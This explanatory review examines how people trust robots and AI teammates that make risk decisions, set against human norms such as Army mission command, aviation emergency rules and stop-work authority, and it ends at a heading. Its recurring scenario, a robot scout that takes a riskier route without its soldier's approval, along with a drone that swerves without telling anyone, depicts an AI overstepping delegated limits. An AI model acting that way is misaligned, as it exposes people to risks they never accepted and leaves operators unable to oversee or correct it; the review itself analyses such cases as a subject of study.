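# Trust in machines that take risk decisions inside a team, compared with the norms for human teammates

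## What does it mean to trust a teammate with a risk decision?

A machine teammate is a robot, aircraft or software agent that has its own role in a team and chooses some of its actions itself. It makes a risk decision when it accepts a chance of harm to gain something, such as time or mission success. Researchers in human factors, robotics and psychology study how operators (the people who direct, supervise or work beside such machines) judge these decisions, and whether they would judge a human teammate's decisions the same way. Much of the evidence comes from simulated missions with small samples.

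For example, a soldier on reconnaissance has to count enemy vehicles in hostile territory while a four-legged robot walks ahead and scans for explosives. Halfway along their agreed route, as it gets dark, the robot turns onto a shorter track where explosives are more likely, without first requesting the soldier's approval. The soldier can follow, stay put or try to call it back.

The scene is imaginary, but experimenters have staged two similar ones. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) put 82 people through a virtual military mission in which a robot left the path their training had led them to expect. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students through a game-like landscape behind a guide, either a robot or a human soldier. An explosion went off a few metres ahead of them. Each student did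 two missions, and in one of them the guide then explained that it had picked the quickest route because they were losing time.

The scout robot's turn off the route is an unapproved deviation, meaning a departure from a plan, rule or order without prior approval from anyone with authority. It is a justified deviation if it was reasonable given what the robot knew at the time, regardless of whether an explosion follows. Human professions have their own rules about when such deviations are acceptable.

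### Trust, judgement and behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. The condition about monitoring is important here because a soldier needs little trust in the robot while steering it by remote control and watching every step, but needs to trust it when looking away to count vehicles.

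*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Kox and her co-authors combine the two definitions, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions in the expectation that those actions will serve a shared goal.

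Mayer and colleagues defined trust so that it applies only to a party that seems to act with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Only some machines fit this definition. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that a pilot will readily leave difficult stability decisions to an autopilot, yet would probably balk at a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. But the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can check, whereas the drone, like the robot scout, has to help its teammate in circumstances that nobody could specify beforehand.

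Studies often fail to distinguish perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliance. *Perceived trustworthiness* is the soldier's judgement that the robot is able, well-meaning and principled. Trust is the soldier's willingness to follow the robot, and reliance is actually following it. Perceived trustworthiness is one cause of trust, and trust is one cause of reliance, but trust and reliance also have other causes. People differ in how readily they trust anyone, so two soldiers with the same opinion of the robot can differ in how willing they are to follow it. A soldier who does not trust the robot may still follow it because an officer ordered it or because there is no other way out.

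*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, found this last pattern in everyday life. The students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was available at two in the morning and did not embarrass them. People can also trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust their automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Even following a machine's advice is weak evidence of trust if the person would have done the same thing anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises this problem about people who accept an AI's suggestions because they already agree with them.

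Mayer and colleagues proposed a rule for when willingness to take a risk becomes behaviour. A person compares their trust in the teammate with the risk they perceive in the situation, and takes the risk if the trust is greater. They offered no common scale for the two quantities, so the rule cannot predict when a given soldier will follow the robot scout. But it does explain why a soldier might follow it across a meadow and refuse at the edge of a minefield without changing their opinion of it.

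Researchers have often been careless about whether they measure trust itself or its causes and effects. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sorted the available measures by the parts of Mayer's model and found that they often mix the three. Marble, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *ESCAPE with PARTNER*, object to the related habit of equating trust with perceived reliability, since people also show trust in partners who are somewhat unpredictable. The main scale in the 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues, with items such as "I believe that my partner would act in my best interest", measures perceived trustworthiness. A single extra question, whether the participant would take the partner on another mission, comes closer to measuring trust. The participants' movements are evidence of almost nothing about either, because participants were told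 to stay as close to the partner as possible.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the trusted person seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Lee and See matched each ground with a property that a machine can have without having motives.

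| Judgement of a human | Machine counterpart | Question about the scout |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | Can its sensor find buried explosives? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it choose routes by rules the soldier would accept? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether its use matches their intent | Did they build it to protect the soldier or to finish on time? |

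The three judgements can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who is highly capable and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to the employee. The employee might still hesitate to admit a mistake to that mentor.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes a similar point about machines, using the example of a weapons-targeting system. Wood uses the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust (is it reliable and capable?) and moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). One system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them every time while taking no account of civilians nearby, whereas another might strike less dependably because its designers built in restraint. Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness, because the answer depends on the mission. A regular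 army unit and a peacekeeping force could reasonably disagree about the same drone. The same holds for a robot that takes short cuts, since a rescue team racing to reach a casualty and a survey team with a week to spare want different things from it.

Whether a machine can be benevolent is disputed. Lee and See argue that the most central grounds of trust between people are loyalty, goodwill and shared values, which all presuppose intentions, and that automation has no intentions. Kox (2025) reports in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that critics also object to calling machines benevolent, because machines are not moral agents and the word creates false expectations about what they can do and what they can be held responsible for.

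Kox still uses the word, arguing that trust depends on perceptions and that people readily perceive intentions in machines that make decisions or offer suggestions. She compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a complex system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, participants' ratings of a robot's benevolence rose during the experiment, while their willingness to rely on it changed less steadily.

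The two sides are partly talking about different things. People do rate robots' benevolence, but their ratings don't settle whether a robot has any. The soldier doesn't need to answer that question to judge a risk decision. The scout's design gives some weight, explicitly or implicitly, to the soldier's safety as against lost time, and that weight can be badly wrong for the soldier without any ill will. Kox and colleagues (2025) allow for such cases, noting that a robot might put the team's interests above one member's safety because its programmers told it to.

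If the weight came from the programmers, the soldier's distrust may reasonably extend to them. Kox and colleagues similarly expect that people who feel watched by security robots patrolling car parks may come to mistrust the robots, their developers and the company that deploys them. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, therefore argues that studies should state whose trust they mean and whether it is trust in the AI, the human colleagues, the mixed team or the organisation that uses the system.

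### Whose risk, and who chooses it

Risk, in the usual definition, is the likelihood of an unfortunate event multiplied by its impact:

risk = probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 on the agreed route and 1 in 200 on the short track, with the same injuries in either case. By taking the short track, the robot multiplies the risk by five. The formula leaves out what the team gains from the short track, which is the whole reason for taking it. It also leaves out who gets hurt. A blast that only damages the robot's leg may kill the soldier, and Kox and colleagues suspect that this difference affects trust, since a machine has nothing of its own to lose.

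The soldier takes a risk by following the robot, while the robot takes a risk with the soldier's safety by choosing the track. Research on trust in automation has mostly measured the first kind of risk-taking. Kohn and colleagues list typical set-ups: a simulated pasteurisation plant with a performance bonus at stake, a health decision aid, and a route planner for a convoy that might come under simulated attack. In each, a person decides whether to rely on the machine, and the danger is that it will be wrong. Mayer and colleagues gave an example with the same structure, in which a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account and will suffer if the employee mishandles it.

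But the employee might also competently take risks with the account that the supervisor would never have accepted. This is the situation with the scout, and far less research covers it. According to Kox and colleagues, studies of damaged trust between people and robots have concentrated on errors and technical failures, and have only recently turned to deliberate choices. They give the example of a platoon that cannot reach its agreed position before dark. The commander must either stop at a worse position in daylight or continue to the safe one at night. Two able commanders could choose differently. So a soldier who is sure of the robot's sensor may still not want the robot to decide how much danger to accept to save an hour.

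Marble and colleagues built a virtual-reality game in which the two risks are hard to separate. One player has to jump between platforms that stay in place only while the other, a person or a software agent, stands on a lever. Acid slowly rises around the lever. The player on the lever can always jump to safety, but doing so endangers the teammate in mid-air, so each depends on the other's readiness to accept danger. Only 28 people provided usable data, and the researchers call the results preliminary because the puzzles turned out to differ in difficulty. The game's design is still closer to the scout's case than a plant controller is.

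### Handing over a task

A machine's freedom to make risk decisions depends on how people delegate the task to it. Kox and colleagues (2024) describe three levels of delegation. In skill-based delegation, people assign single actions, such as "go right". In rule-based delegation, they assign a known procedure, such as a blanket search of an area. In goal-based delegation, they set a goal, such as "get us to the ridge before dark", and the machine decides how to achieve it.

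A separate scale describes how much control the operator keeps once the work has begun. At the low end, the robot moves only when a person commands or approves it. Further along, it acts by itself, but a person can veto its actions. At full autonomy, the person at most receives a report. The two scales tend to rise together, but they don't have to. An operator can give the scout a goal and still require it to ask before it leaves the route. That requirement would have prevented the unapproved deviation, but it would also have caused a delay and an interruption.

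When an operator gives a robot a goal rather than step-by-step instructions, the robot's choices will normally include some surprises. Several routes lead to the ridge, and the best one changes as the light fades or a path floods. The robot may detect the change before the operator does, or weigh it differently, and the operator gave it a goal so that it could adapt. An operator who could foresee every turn could have specified the route. Without a script, the operator relies on an expectation about the goal. Lee and See regard this as one of the main uses of trust, which can take the place of fixed procedures and direct supervision when neither is practical.

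The same freedom makes it harder to say when a machine has deviated. If the soldier asked only to reach the ridge by dark, taking the short track breaks no instruction, however alarming it looks, but it does if the two had agreed on a route. In the 2024 experiment, the participants' expectation came from their training. Many real cases are probably similar, in that a person expects the job to go a certain way but the machine has no order to do it that way.

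Trust can suffer in either case. Kox defines a trust violation as any behaviour by a machine that lowers a person's trust in it, and her dissertation traces such violations to poor performance, unexpected behaviour and misaligned priorities. The scout's detour could fit any of these. Its sensor may have missed the explosives, there may have been a good reason for the detour that the soldier cannot see, or the soldier may understand the reason and reject it. Better sensors would help only with the first problem, and an explanation might make the last one worse.

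### Too much trust and too little

Trust calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a teammate and how much that teammate deserves it. Overtrust means trusting a teammate more than its performance warrants. For example, the backup operator of an Uber self-driving car was streaming a television show when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Undertrust means trusting a teammate too little, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With a scout that chooses its own path, undertrust may look like ordinary prudence. Kox and colleagues describe a drone that rightly changes course to avoid a collision but doesn't tell anyone. Its operator sees only an unexplained swerve and takes over manual control.

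Calibration also has to be specific to the task. Mayer and colleagues argued that "do you trust them?" is an incomplete question until someone adds "to do what?", and Lee and See applied the same requirement to the separate functions of a machine. A soldier can be right to trust the scout's explosive detector and wrong to trust its choice of route, or the reverse. A single overall level of trust, even if it fit the robot well on average, would mislead the soldier about one of the two.

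Trust in the robot scout's mine detector is much easier to calibrate than trust in its risk decisions. Engineers can bury a hundred dummy mines and count how many the detector finds. They can't score risk decisions this way, because reasonable people disagree about how much danger to accept to save an hour of daylight, and because one mission reveals so little. Mayer and colleagues expected good outcomes to raise people's opinion of a teammate and bad ones to lower it. If the scout gambles on the short track and nothing explodes, the soldier has learned very little about whether the gamble was sound, but will probably trust the robot more next time.

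## When may a human teammate take a risk without approval?

Suppose the scout who turns onto the short track is another soldier instead of a robot. Rules and habits much older than robots then determine whether the soldier behind has grounds for complaint. Armies, regulators and employers have written some of them down. Others show only in how colleagues treat someone who breaks them.

### Initiative within a commander's intent

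Under mission command, the US Army's form of goal-based delegation, superiors state what they want done and subordinates decide how to do it. The idea goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, who thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the Army manual that sets out the doctrine, similarly says that no commander knows enough to make every important decision and that the people on the spot often understand the battle better.

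Commanders write a short statement of intent that covers the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions they want at the end. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without looking at the order. The intent gives subordinates a goal when the plan fails and limits what they may do on their own.

Within those limits, the Army requires subordinates to exercise *disciplined initiative*. They follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. Then they act to achieve the intent, and report when they can. A 1941 field manual quoted in *ADP 6-0* warned that inaction would bring harsher censure than an error of judgement. So a human scout who kept to a flooded route because it was the agreed one could also be at fault.

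Under the manual, a subordinate thinking of departing from orders first considers whether the action would further the commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the danger of losing coordination with other units. If there is time, the subordinate contacts the commander and recommends a course of action. If the commander is out of reach, or the opportunity would pass, the subordinate must depart from the orders. Anyone still unsure whether to call or act should act, as long as the action stays within the intent. Under an intermediate arrangement, subordinates report what they are about to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it.

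In July 1943, for example, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their planned landing zones. Small groups of them cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked enemy positions without waiting to regroup. They could no longer follow the plan, but they knew its purpose was to protect the coming amphibious landing. The operation succeeded, as did the manual's other example of initiative under fire, Corporal Alvin York's capture of 132 German soldiers in 1918, so neither story shows what happens to a subordinate whose sound decision ends in disaster.

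Mission command obliges commanders to accept risk, but the U.S. Army distinguishes this from gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome, whether or not the risk pays off. A human scout who knew that explosives were five times as likely on the short track, and judged the daylight saved to be worth the risk, was not gambling. But the scout was walking just ahead of a teammate, and dusk falls over many minutes, so there was time to ask. Under the Army's rules, the scout would probably be wrong not to ask, even if the short track was the better route.

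Commanders give subordinates more or less freedom depending on the task and the people. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing and leaves little room for initiative, whereas a pursuit leaves a lot. Competent and trusted subordinates get more freedom. Commanders remain responsible for the results of whatever they delegate, and subordinates answer to them for how they used the authority.

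### Emergencies and unsafe work

US aviation law allows much less. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), gives the pilot in command final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency", and must send the regulator a written report if asked.

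A pilot with an engine fire may leave an assigned altitude but must still follow rules unrelated to the fire. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Pilot Responsibility and Authority* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance.

An Army subordinate may depart from the plan to take a better opportunity, but a pilot who broke a regulation to save half an hour could not use the emergency rule as a defence. By the aviation standard, the human scout would need an emergency, and approaching darkness may or may not be one. The pilot is also in charge of the aircraft, while the scout has only agreed on a route with a teammate.

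The regulation on stop-work authority in US offshore energy operations, which FindLaw reproduces, requires companies to give all personnel the responsibility and authority, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work or decline a task that creates an imminent danger. But work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility has determined that the danger is over, and that person should put the decision in writing, according to OSHAcademy's *Introduction to SEMS II*, a training course on these rules.

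Airline crews have a similar rule for abandoning a landing (a go-around). The captain is legally responsible for the flight, but the crew must go around if either pilot calls for it, according to The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach?*.

These rules deliberately let the most junior person present reduce the danger without permission, but require someone senior to increase it again. Designers could give a machine the same one-sided authority, much as trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an unsafe command. On this view, a scout who halts at the edge of the short track needs much less justification than one who walks down it. But halting can also be dangerous. Stopping work usually makes an oil rig safer, while two soldiers who stop in hostile territory at nightfall may be no safer.

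### Authority that people hesitate to use

People often don't use the authority that these rules give them. In *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, a U.S. Army article that predates the 2019 manual, General Townsend of the Army's training and doctrine command admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Some saw a large gap between doctrine and practice.

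Stop-work authority has the same problem. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) found in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that stopping work depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. According to an article by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, workers say they keep quiet because they are new to the job or the crew, they feel intimidated, or colleagues tell them that everyone has always done it this way.

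First officers call for go-arounds less often than captains do. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018) points to the imbalance of power between them, which can hamper communication and distort decisions. Captains may also judge a colleague by characteristics or past events unrelated to the situation. The article's example is the approach of First Air flight 6560 in 2011, when the relatively inexperienced first officer noticed that the aircraft was veering slightly off course.

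Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, tested how a captain affects the risks that junior pilots accept. Seventeen male student pilots who had almost finished training each considered 50 landing scenarios at four levels of risk and chose whether to land or go around. They did this alone and then with a professional Airbus A380 captain, who met them in uniform. The captain followed a script and chose to land in all but the most extreme scenarios. When paired with him, the students decided once before learning his choice and again afterwards.

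In moderately risky scenarios, the students became more willing to land as soon as they were working with the captain, before they knew what he would do. The researchers suspect that the students wanted to look competent. In highly risky scenarios, they moved further towards landing after he chose to land, although his choice did not make the approach safer. They also took longer to disagree with him than to agree.

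This second shift was larger among students who saw more authority in the captain. It was almost unrelated to how trustworthy they found the captain (a rank correlation of 0.109), but with 17 people the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.5. However, *Hierarchy in the cockpit* also reports that some students insisted on landing in extreme scenarios after the captain had called for a go-around, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

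The experimenters chose an unusually large difference in rank, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary crews. But if the risks people take depend on the rank of the person beside them, there is no single human standard to compare machines with. A robot's short cut may look bolder when compared with a private's than with a captain's.

### Tolerance that a teammate has to earn

Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, tried to explain why a group tolerates a deviation from one member and punishes it in another. He proposed that members build up *idiosyncrasy credit* as others form good impressions of them. This credit determines how far a member can depart from the group's expectations before the group applies sanctions. Members earn it through competence at the group's main task and through other qualities the group values, such as friendliness or status elsewhere.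 Deviations use it up, and when none is left, the others no longer see the person as a member.

In this theory, members earn the freedom to deviate by first conforming and doing good work. Deviating also harms a high-status member less than a marginal one. But leaders have less freedom to deviate from what is expected of their own role, and the other members probably need to believe that the leader sincerely wants to belong. If the point about roles extends beyond leaders, a scout might lose less standing for a late report than for picking a dangerous path, because choosing a safe path is a scout's main job.

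Hollander didn't test his theory with an experiment, and he gave no way to work out how much credit a good deed earns. If he was broadly right, people don't judge a human's deviation on its reasons alone. They may forgive a respected sergeant for a short cut that would ruin a recruit. Like the recruit, a robot on its first mission has no credit, so a study that compared a new robot with a familiar human colleague couldn't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being new.

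### What well-meant rule breaking costs

*Doing the Job Well* (Morrison, 2006) found that what Morrison called pro-social rule breaking was common. In such cases, an employee deliberately breaks a formal rule mainly to benefit the organisation or someone it deals with. Morrison first interviewed 24 employed people by telephone. They recalled 40 incidents of rule breaking, 24 of them meant to make work more efficient or to help a colleague or customer. She then questioned visitors queuing at a tourist attraction, and 51 of the 79 who took part described an incident of this kind.

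Her third study gave 168 MBA students scenarios in which an employee could break a rule for a good reason. The students were more willing to break it if the job came with a lot of autonomy or if coworkers had already done so. Between 68% and 70% of them, depending on the scenario, agreed that breaking the rule would benefit the company. Only 17% to 22% thought it would benefit their own career.

Their pessimism has some support. Dahling, Chau and colleagues (2012), in *Breaking rules for the right reasons?*, asked 211 employed students how often they broke rules for such reasons, and asked their supervisors to rate their work. Students who reported more well-meant rule breaking got slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.17). In a further study of 109 employees, each matched with a supervisor and a coworker, the coworkers also gave rule breakers lower ratings (−0.23). The supervisors'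 ratings were lower too, but that result was not statistically significant. The coworkers' disapproval seemed to come mostly from rule breaking meant to help coworkers. Baur's dissertation, *Do the ends justify the means*, likens this pattern to "organizational martyrdom".

Dahling and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a bias in how people explain each other's behaviour. In their example, a waiter gives an angry customer a free dessert against the rules. The waiter believes the situation called for it, but an observer puts it down to carelessness. They also consider that colleagues may fear that tolerated exceptions will lead to worse ones, or that the employees may have been acting in their own interest and claiming to help.

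The correlations are weak, accounting for about 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings, and they don't prove that anyone was punished for a justified deviation. The raters scored each employee's work in general and may never have known about the incidents. Employees who broke rules for good reasons also admitted to more ordinary misbehaviour, such as wasting company materials, which alone could have lowered their ratings. Most of the participants were young people in junior service jobs who had little idiosyncrasy credit, and giving away a free dessert carries far less risk than a decision in a minefield. Experiments in which a pilot cancels an approved strike test blame for a particular decision more directly.

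Even so, these studies give reason to doubt that people readily forgive a human for a well-meant deviation. If operators rate a robot lower for leaving its route for a good reason, they may be treating it much as they would a colleague.

### Could a machine meet the same conditions?

Seven conditions recur in these rules and studies.

| Condition | Question about a human scout |
|---|---|
| Shared purpose | Did the short track serve the purpose of the whole mission? |
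| Urgency | Would keeping to the agreed route have caused harm or lost something important? |
| No time to ask | Was it impossible to get an answer from the soldier first? |
| Competence | Had training and experience prepared the scout to judge such ground? |
| Proportion | Did the scout add no more risk than the situation required? |
| Prompt disclosure | Did the scout tell the soldier about the change as soon as possible? |
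| Answerability | Will the scout have to account for the decision afterwards? |

Army doctrine contains some version of each condition. The aviation rule mainly covers urgency, proportion and reporting. Stop-work authority omits most of the conditions because it only lets people reduce danger.

A machine can rank its options by a stated goal, but a human subordinate also uses an understanding shared with the commander to fill in the parts of the goal that nobody mentioned. The U.S. Army attributes that understanding to common schooling, doctrine and experience, which is why a commander can state an intent in one paragraph. Suppose a soldier and a robot must reach a ridge before dark, and the soldier also has to count vehicles along the way. If the robot knows only about the ridge and the deadline, it might choose a track with no view of the vehicles, and the pair would arrive on time but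 fail the mission.

Machines may be good at judging urgency, since they can calculate walking time and remaining daylight to the minute. But a robot can also send a question almost instantly, so lack of time to ask can rarely justify acting without approval. The delay comes from the human, who has to look up, think and reply. A robot that has lost its radio link is in the same position as the paratroopers in Sicily, and there is a better case for letting it act alone. If the link works, the robot could follow the Army's halfway arrangement by announcing the turn and making it unless the soldier objects. That works only if the soldier has enough time to object and isn't too busy counting vehicles to notice the message.

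People judge a teammate's competence partly by past performance. Army commanders are supposed to let subordinates solve problems in training, where mistakes do little harm, and to give more authority to those who do well. A robot could go through the same exercises, and engineers could repeat one situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a human scout. But a software update might change the robot's behaviour overnight, so that its record is no longer a reliable guide to its competence.

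Proportion is harder, because it depends on how the robot weighs the soldier's safety against time. A human scout faces the same explosives as the soldier following, which gives the soldier some reason to believe that the scout has taken the danger seriously. The Army lists shared hardship and danger among what soldiers expect of their leaders. A robot's designers could limit the extra risk it may accept, but they would not share the soldier's danger.

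Disclosure should be the easiest condition for a machine to meet, because it can announce a change of route and log the sensor readings that led to it. The log is useful only if it records what actually caused the change, in a form the soldier can understand.

No machine can meet the last condition by itself, because it has no career, licence or liberty to lose. Existing rules hold people answerable. The emergency rule for small drones, the eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, lets the human remote pilot break rules but requires the pilot to report it. Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that the Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, so the decision remains the commander's.

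Commanders already answer for their human subordinates, so this changes less than it might seem to. But a human scout who chooses badly also has to answer for the choice, and no one does so in the scout's place when the scout is a robot. The remaining people may also deny responsibility. Hawkins describes a chess tournament at which a robot broke a child's finger. One of the organisers said that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws, and added, "We have nothing to do with the robot."

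## Do people trust machine teammates differently from human ones?

If a human scout and a robot scout had found the same explosives, missed the same ones and taken the same detours, a soldier who cared only about performance would trust them equally. Psychologists have two competing accounts of what people actually do.

### Two accounts of trust in machines

On the first account, people treat computers as social actors. A few humanlike cues are enough to make them respond to a machine much as they would to a person, even though they know it has no feelings. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research in this line showing that people apply gender stereotypes to automated agents and return favours to helpful computers. If this account is right, trust in a machine should start, fall and recover like trust in a person who behaved the same way.

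On the second account, people hold machines to a different standard. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, describe its best-known version, the *perfect automation schema*, in which people expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans make mistakes. They therefore trust a new machine more than a new colleague, but when it fails, they trust it less than they would trust a human who had failed in the same way.

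The schema's implications for regaining trust are less definite, but someone who thinks that a machine either works or is broken has little reason to trust it again until somebody repairs it. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment that fits this idea, in which humanlike cues lowered people's expectation that automation would perform flawlessly and made them more likely to regain trust after a violation.

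| | Machines as social actors | Perfect automation schema |
|---|---|---|
| Starting trust | Same as in a comparable human | Higher than in a human |
| Drop after an error | Same as for a human | Larger, ending below trust in a human |
| Recovery | Same as for a human | Slower, perhaps only after a repair |

A fair test needs a human and a machine that perform equally well. Otherwise, people may trust the machine less only because it performs worse. Many experimenters therefore give every participant the same advice, but tell some that it comes from a person and others that it comes from an AI.

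### How much trust people start with

In experiments, people on average trust machine partners about as much as equally capable human ones. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies in which people dealt with one or the other. Eighteen of the studies measured trust through behaviour, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty. In those studies, people trusted machines less by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.16 lower to 0.12 higher). Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small.

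In the 25 studies that asked people to rate their trust, machines scored 0.11 standard deviations lower than human teammates, with an interval from 0.23 lower to 0.01 higher. In a Bayesian analysis, the behavioural data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference between machines and humans as if there was one. The ratings were only about three times as likely, so people may well report slightly less trust in machines.

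This result seems to support the social-actor account, though an average near zero can hide large differences in both directions, and the results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. Participants also rated machines 0.46 standard deviations less competent than human partners who performed equally well. The gap was larger for physical machines (0.67) than for virtual ones (0.23), which is a disadvantage for a four-legged scout. Neither account predicts these lower ratings. People who expected near-perfection from machines should have rated them as more competent, at least until something went wrong.

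In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) had people at Carnegie Mellon work with a teammate to solve chess puzzles in one study and design trusses (frameworks of bars that hold up roofs or bridges) in another. The teammate was always an AI, but the researchers told some participants that it was another person. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. How well the pair did depended on the teammate's performance, not on whether participants thought it was an AI or a person.

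The perfect automation schema predicts higher trust in the AI. But participants may have trusted it because they knew machines had done well at similar tasks, without expecting machines in general to be perfect. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and engineers routinely use software to calculate loads. That trust might not extend to deciding how much danger a soldier should accept, because no machine has a well-known record of making such decisions.

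Rieger and colleagues found the opposite in three experiments with about 820 people. Participants assessed loan applications, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-rays, or judged containers in a simulated chemical plant. Each got recommendations from a human expert, an AI or a simpler decision-support system, then made the final decision. Average trust in the human expert was 85 for loans, 83 for X-rays and 79 for the chemical plant. Average trust in the AI was 76, 66 and 67, respectively.

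The researchers had moved from loans to X-rays partly because earlier evidence for the perfect automation schema came from visual detection tasks, which seem to suit machines. But the gap in favour of the human widened. They suggest that their results differ from earlier work because their human adviser was an expert and the earlier one was not. This makes sense, because whether people trust machines more than humans depends on which humans they are comparing them with. A robot scout would replace a trained soldier, so the comparison with an expert is more relevant here.

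The preference also changed when Rieger and colleagues asked participants whether they would accept being judged by the adviser alone. For their own loan application, participants were more willing to be judged by the AI (3.7) than by the human (2.8), perhaps because they expected it to be less biased. They also preferred the AI when they imagined living near the chemical containers. In the X-ray task there was no clear difference. A soldier behind a scout both takes its advice and bears the consequences of its decisions, so it is hard to say which of these preferences would be stronger.

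More recent evidence from groups is closer to the social-actor account. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a cooperation game in groups that included a teammate labelled as human or AI. They gave comparable ratings of trust and fairness under both labels, even though they saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. They also felt slightly less pressure to conform to the group when the teammate was labelled as AI.

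### What happens after an error

The best evidence that people hold machines to a separate standard comes from how they respond after seeing a machine fail. According to the research that Longoni and colleagues review, people have no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they don't know how well either performs. After seeing bad advice, they reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human, unless the algorithm can learn. This supports the schema's prediction about how trust falls after errors, but not its prediction about starting trust. The exception for learning suggests that people forgive a human partly because they expect the human to improve.

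Losing trust in an algorithm can lead people to choose less accurate forecasts. Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* describes five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which over 2,000 participants forecast student performance or ranked US states by airline passenger numbers. Human forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm's in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. People who had seen the algorithm err still tended to prefer the human forecasts.

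Dreslin and Baweja reviewed studies to find out why people trust machine teammates less even when the machines are more accurate. They propose three reasons: machines lack the social and emotional side of teamwork; people find it easier to blame a machine than a colleague who is visibly trying to do better; and *swift trust*, which forms quickly between teammates with little shared history, may develop differently with a machine. All three are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only three studies met the review's criteria, and two of them, as the review describes them, did not compare the machine with a human.

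Those two studies also don't fit the idea that people generally distrust machines. In one, 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of an automatic quality monitor. Their trust started below the monitor's accuracy and rose towards it with experience.

In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, half the participants saw their adviser make one obvious mistake. The mistake lowered trust in human and machine advisers by a similar amount, although in the loan task the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, names this pattern and also covers how trust recovers. Trust in human experts and AI falls in the same way after a failure and slowly builds up again as correct recommendations follow, but trust in the AI stays lower throughout.

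This third pattern combines parts of both accounts. People react to an error in the same way for humans and machines, as the social-actor account predicts, but their initial levels of trust differ. If the pattern holds for scouts, a soldier who trusts a robot less than a human scout after an explosion may have trusted it less all along, rather than punishing it more harshly for the error. Measuring trust only after the explosion would not show which explanation is correct.

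The kind of error probably matters too. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they inferred too much from an AI's failures at easy tasks and its successes at hard ones. Suppose the robot scout walks into a fallen tree. If a human scout did that, the soldier would be right to doubt that he was attentive enough to spot explosives. But the robot's explosive detector may have nothing to do with the camera that missed the tree.

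This suggests that trust could drop sharply after a machine's error because people apply a human standard that doesn't fit machines. The perfect automation schema instead attributes the drop to a special standard for machines.

### Trust in teams that fly aircraft and drive vehicles

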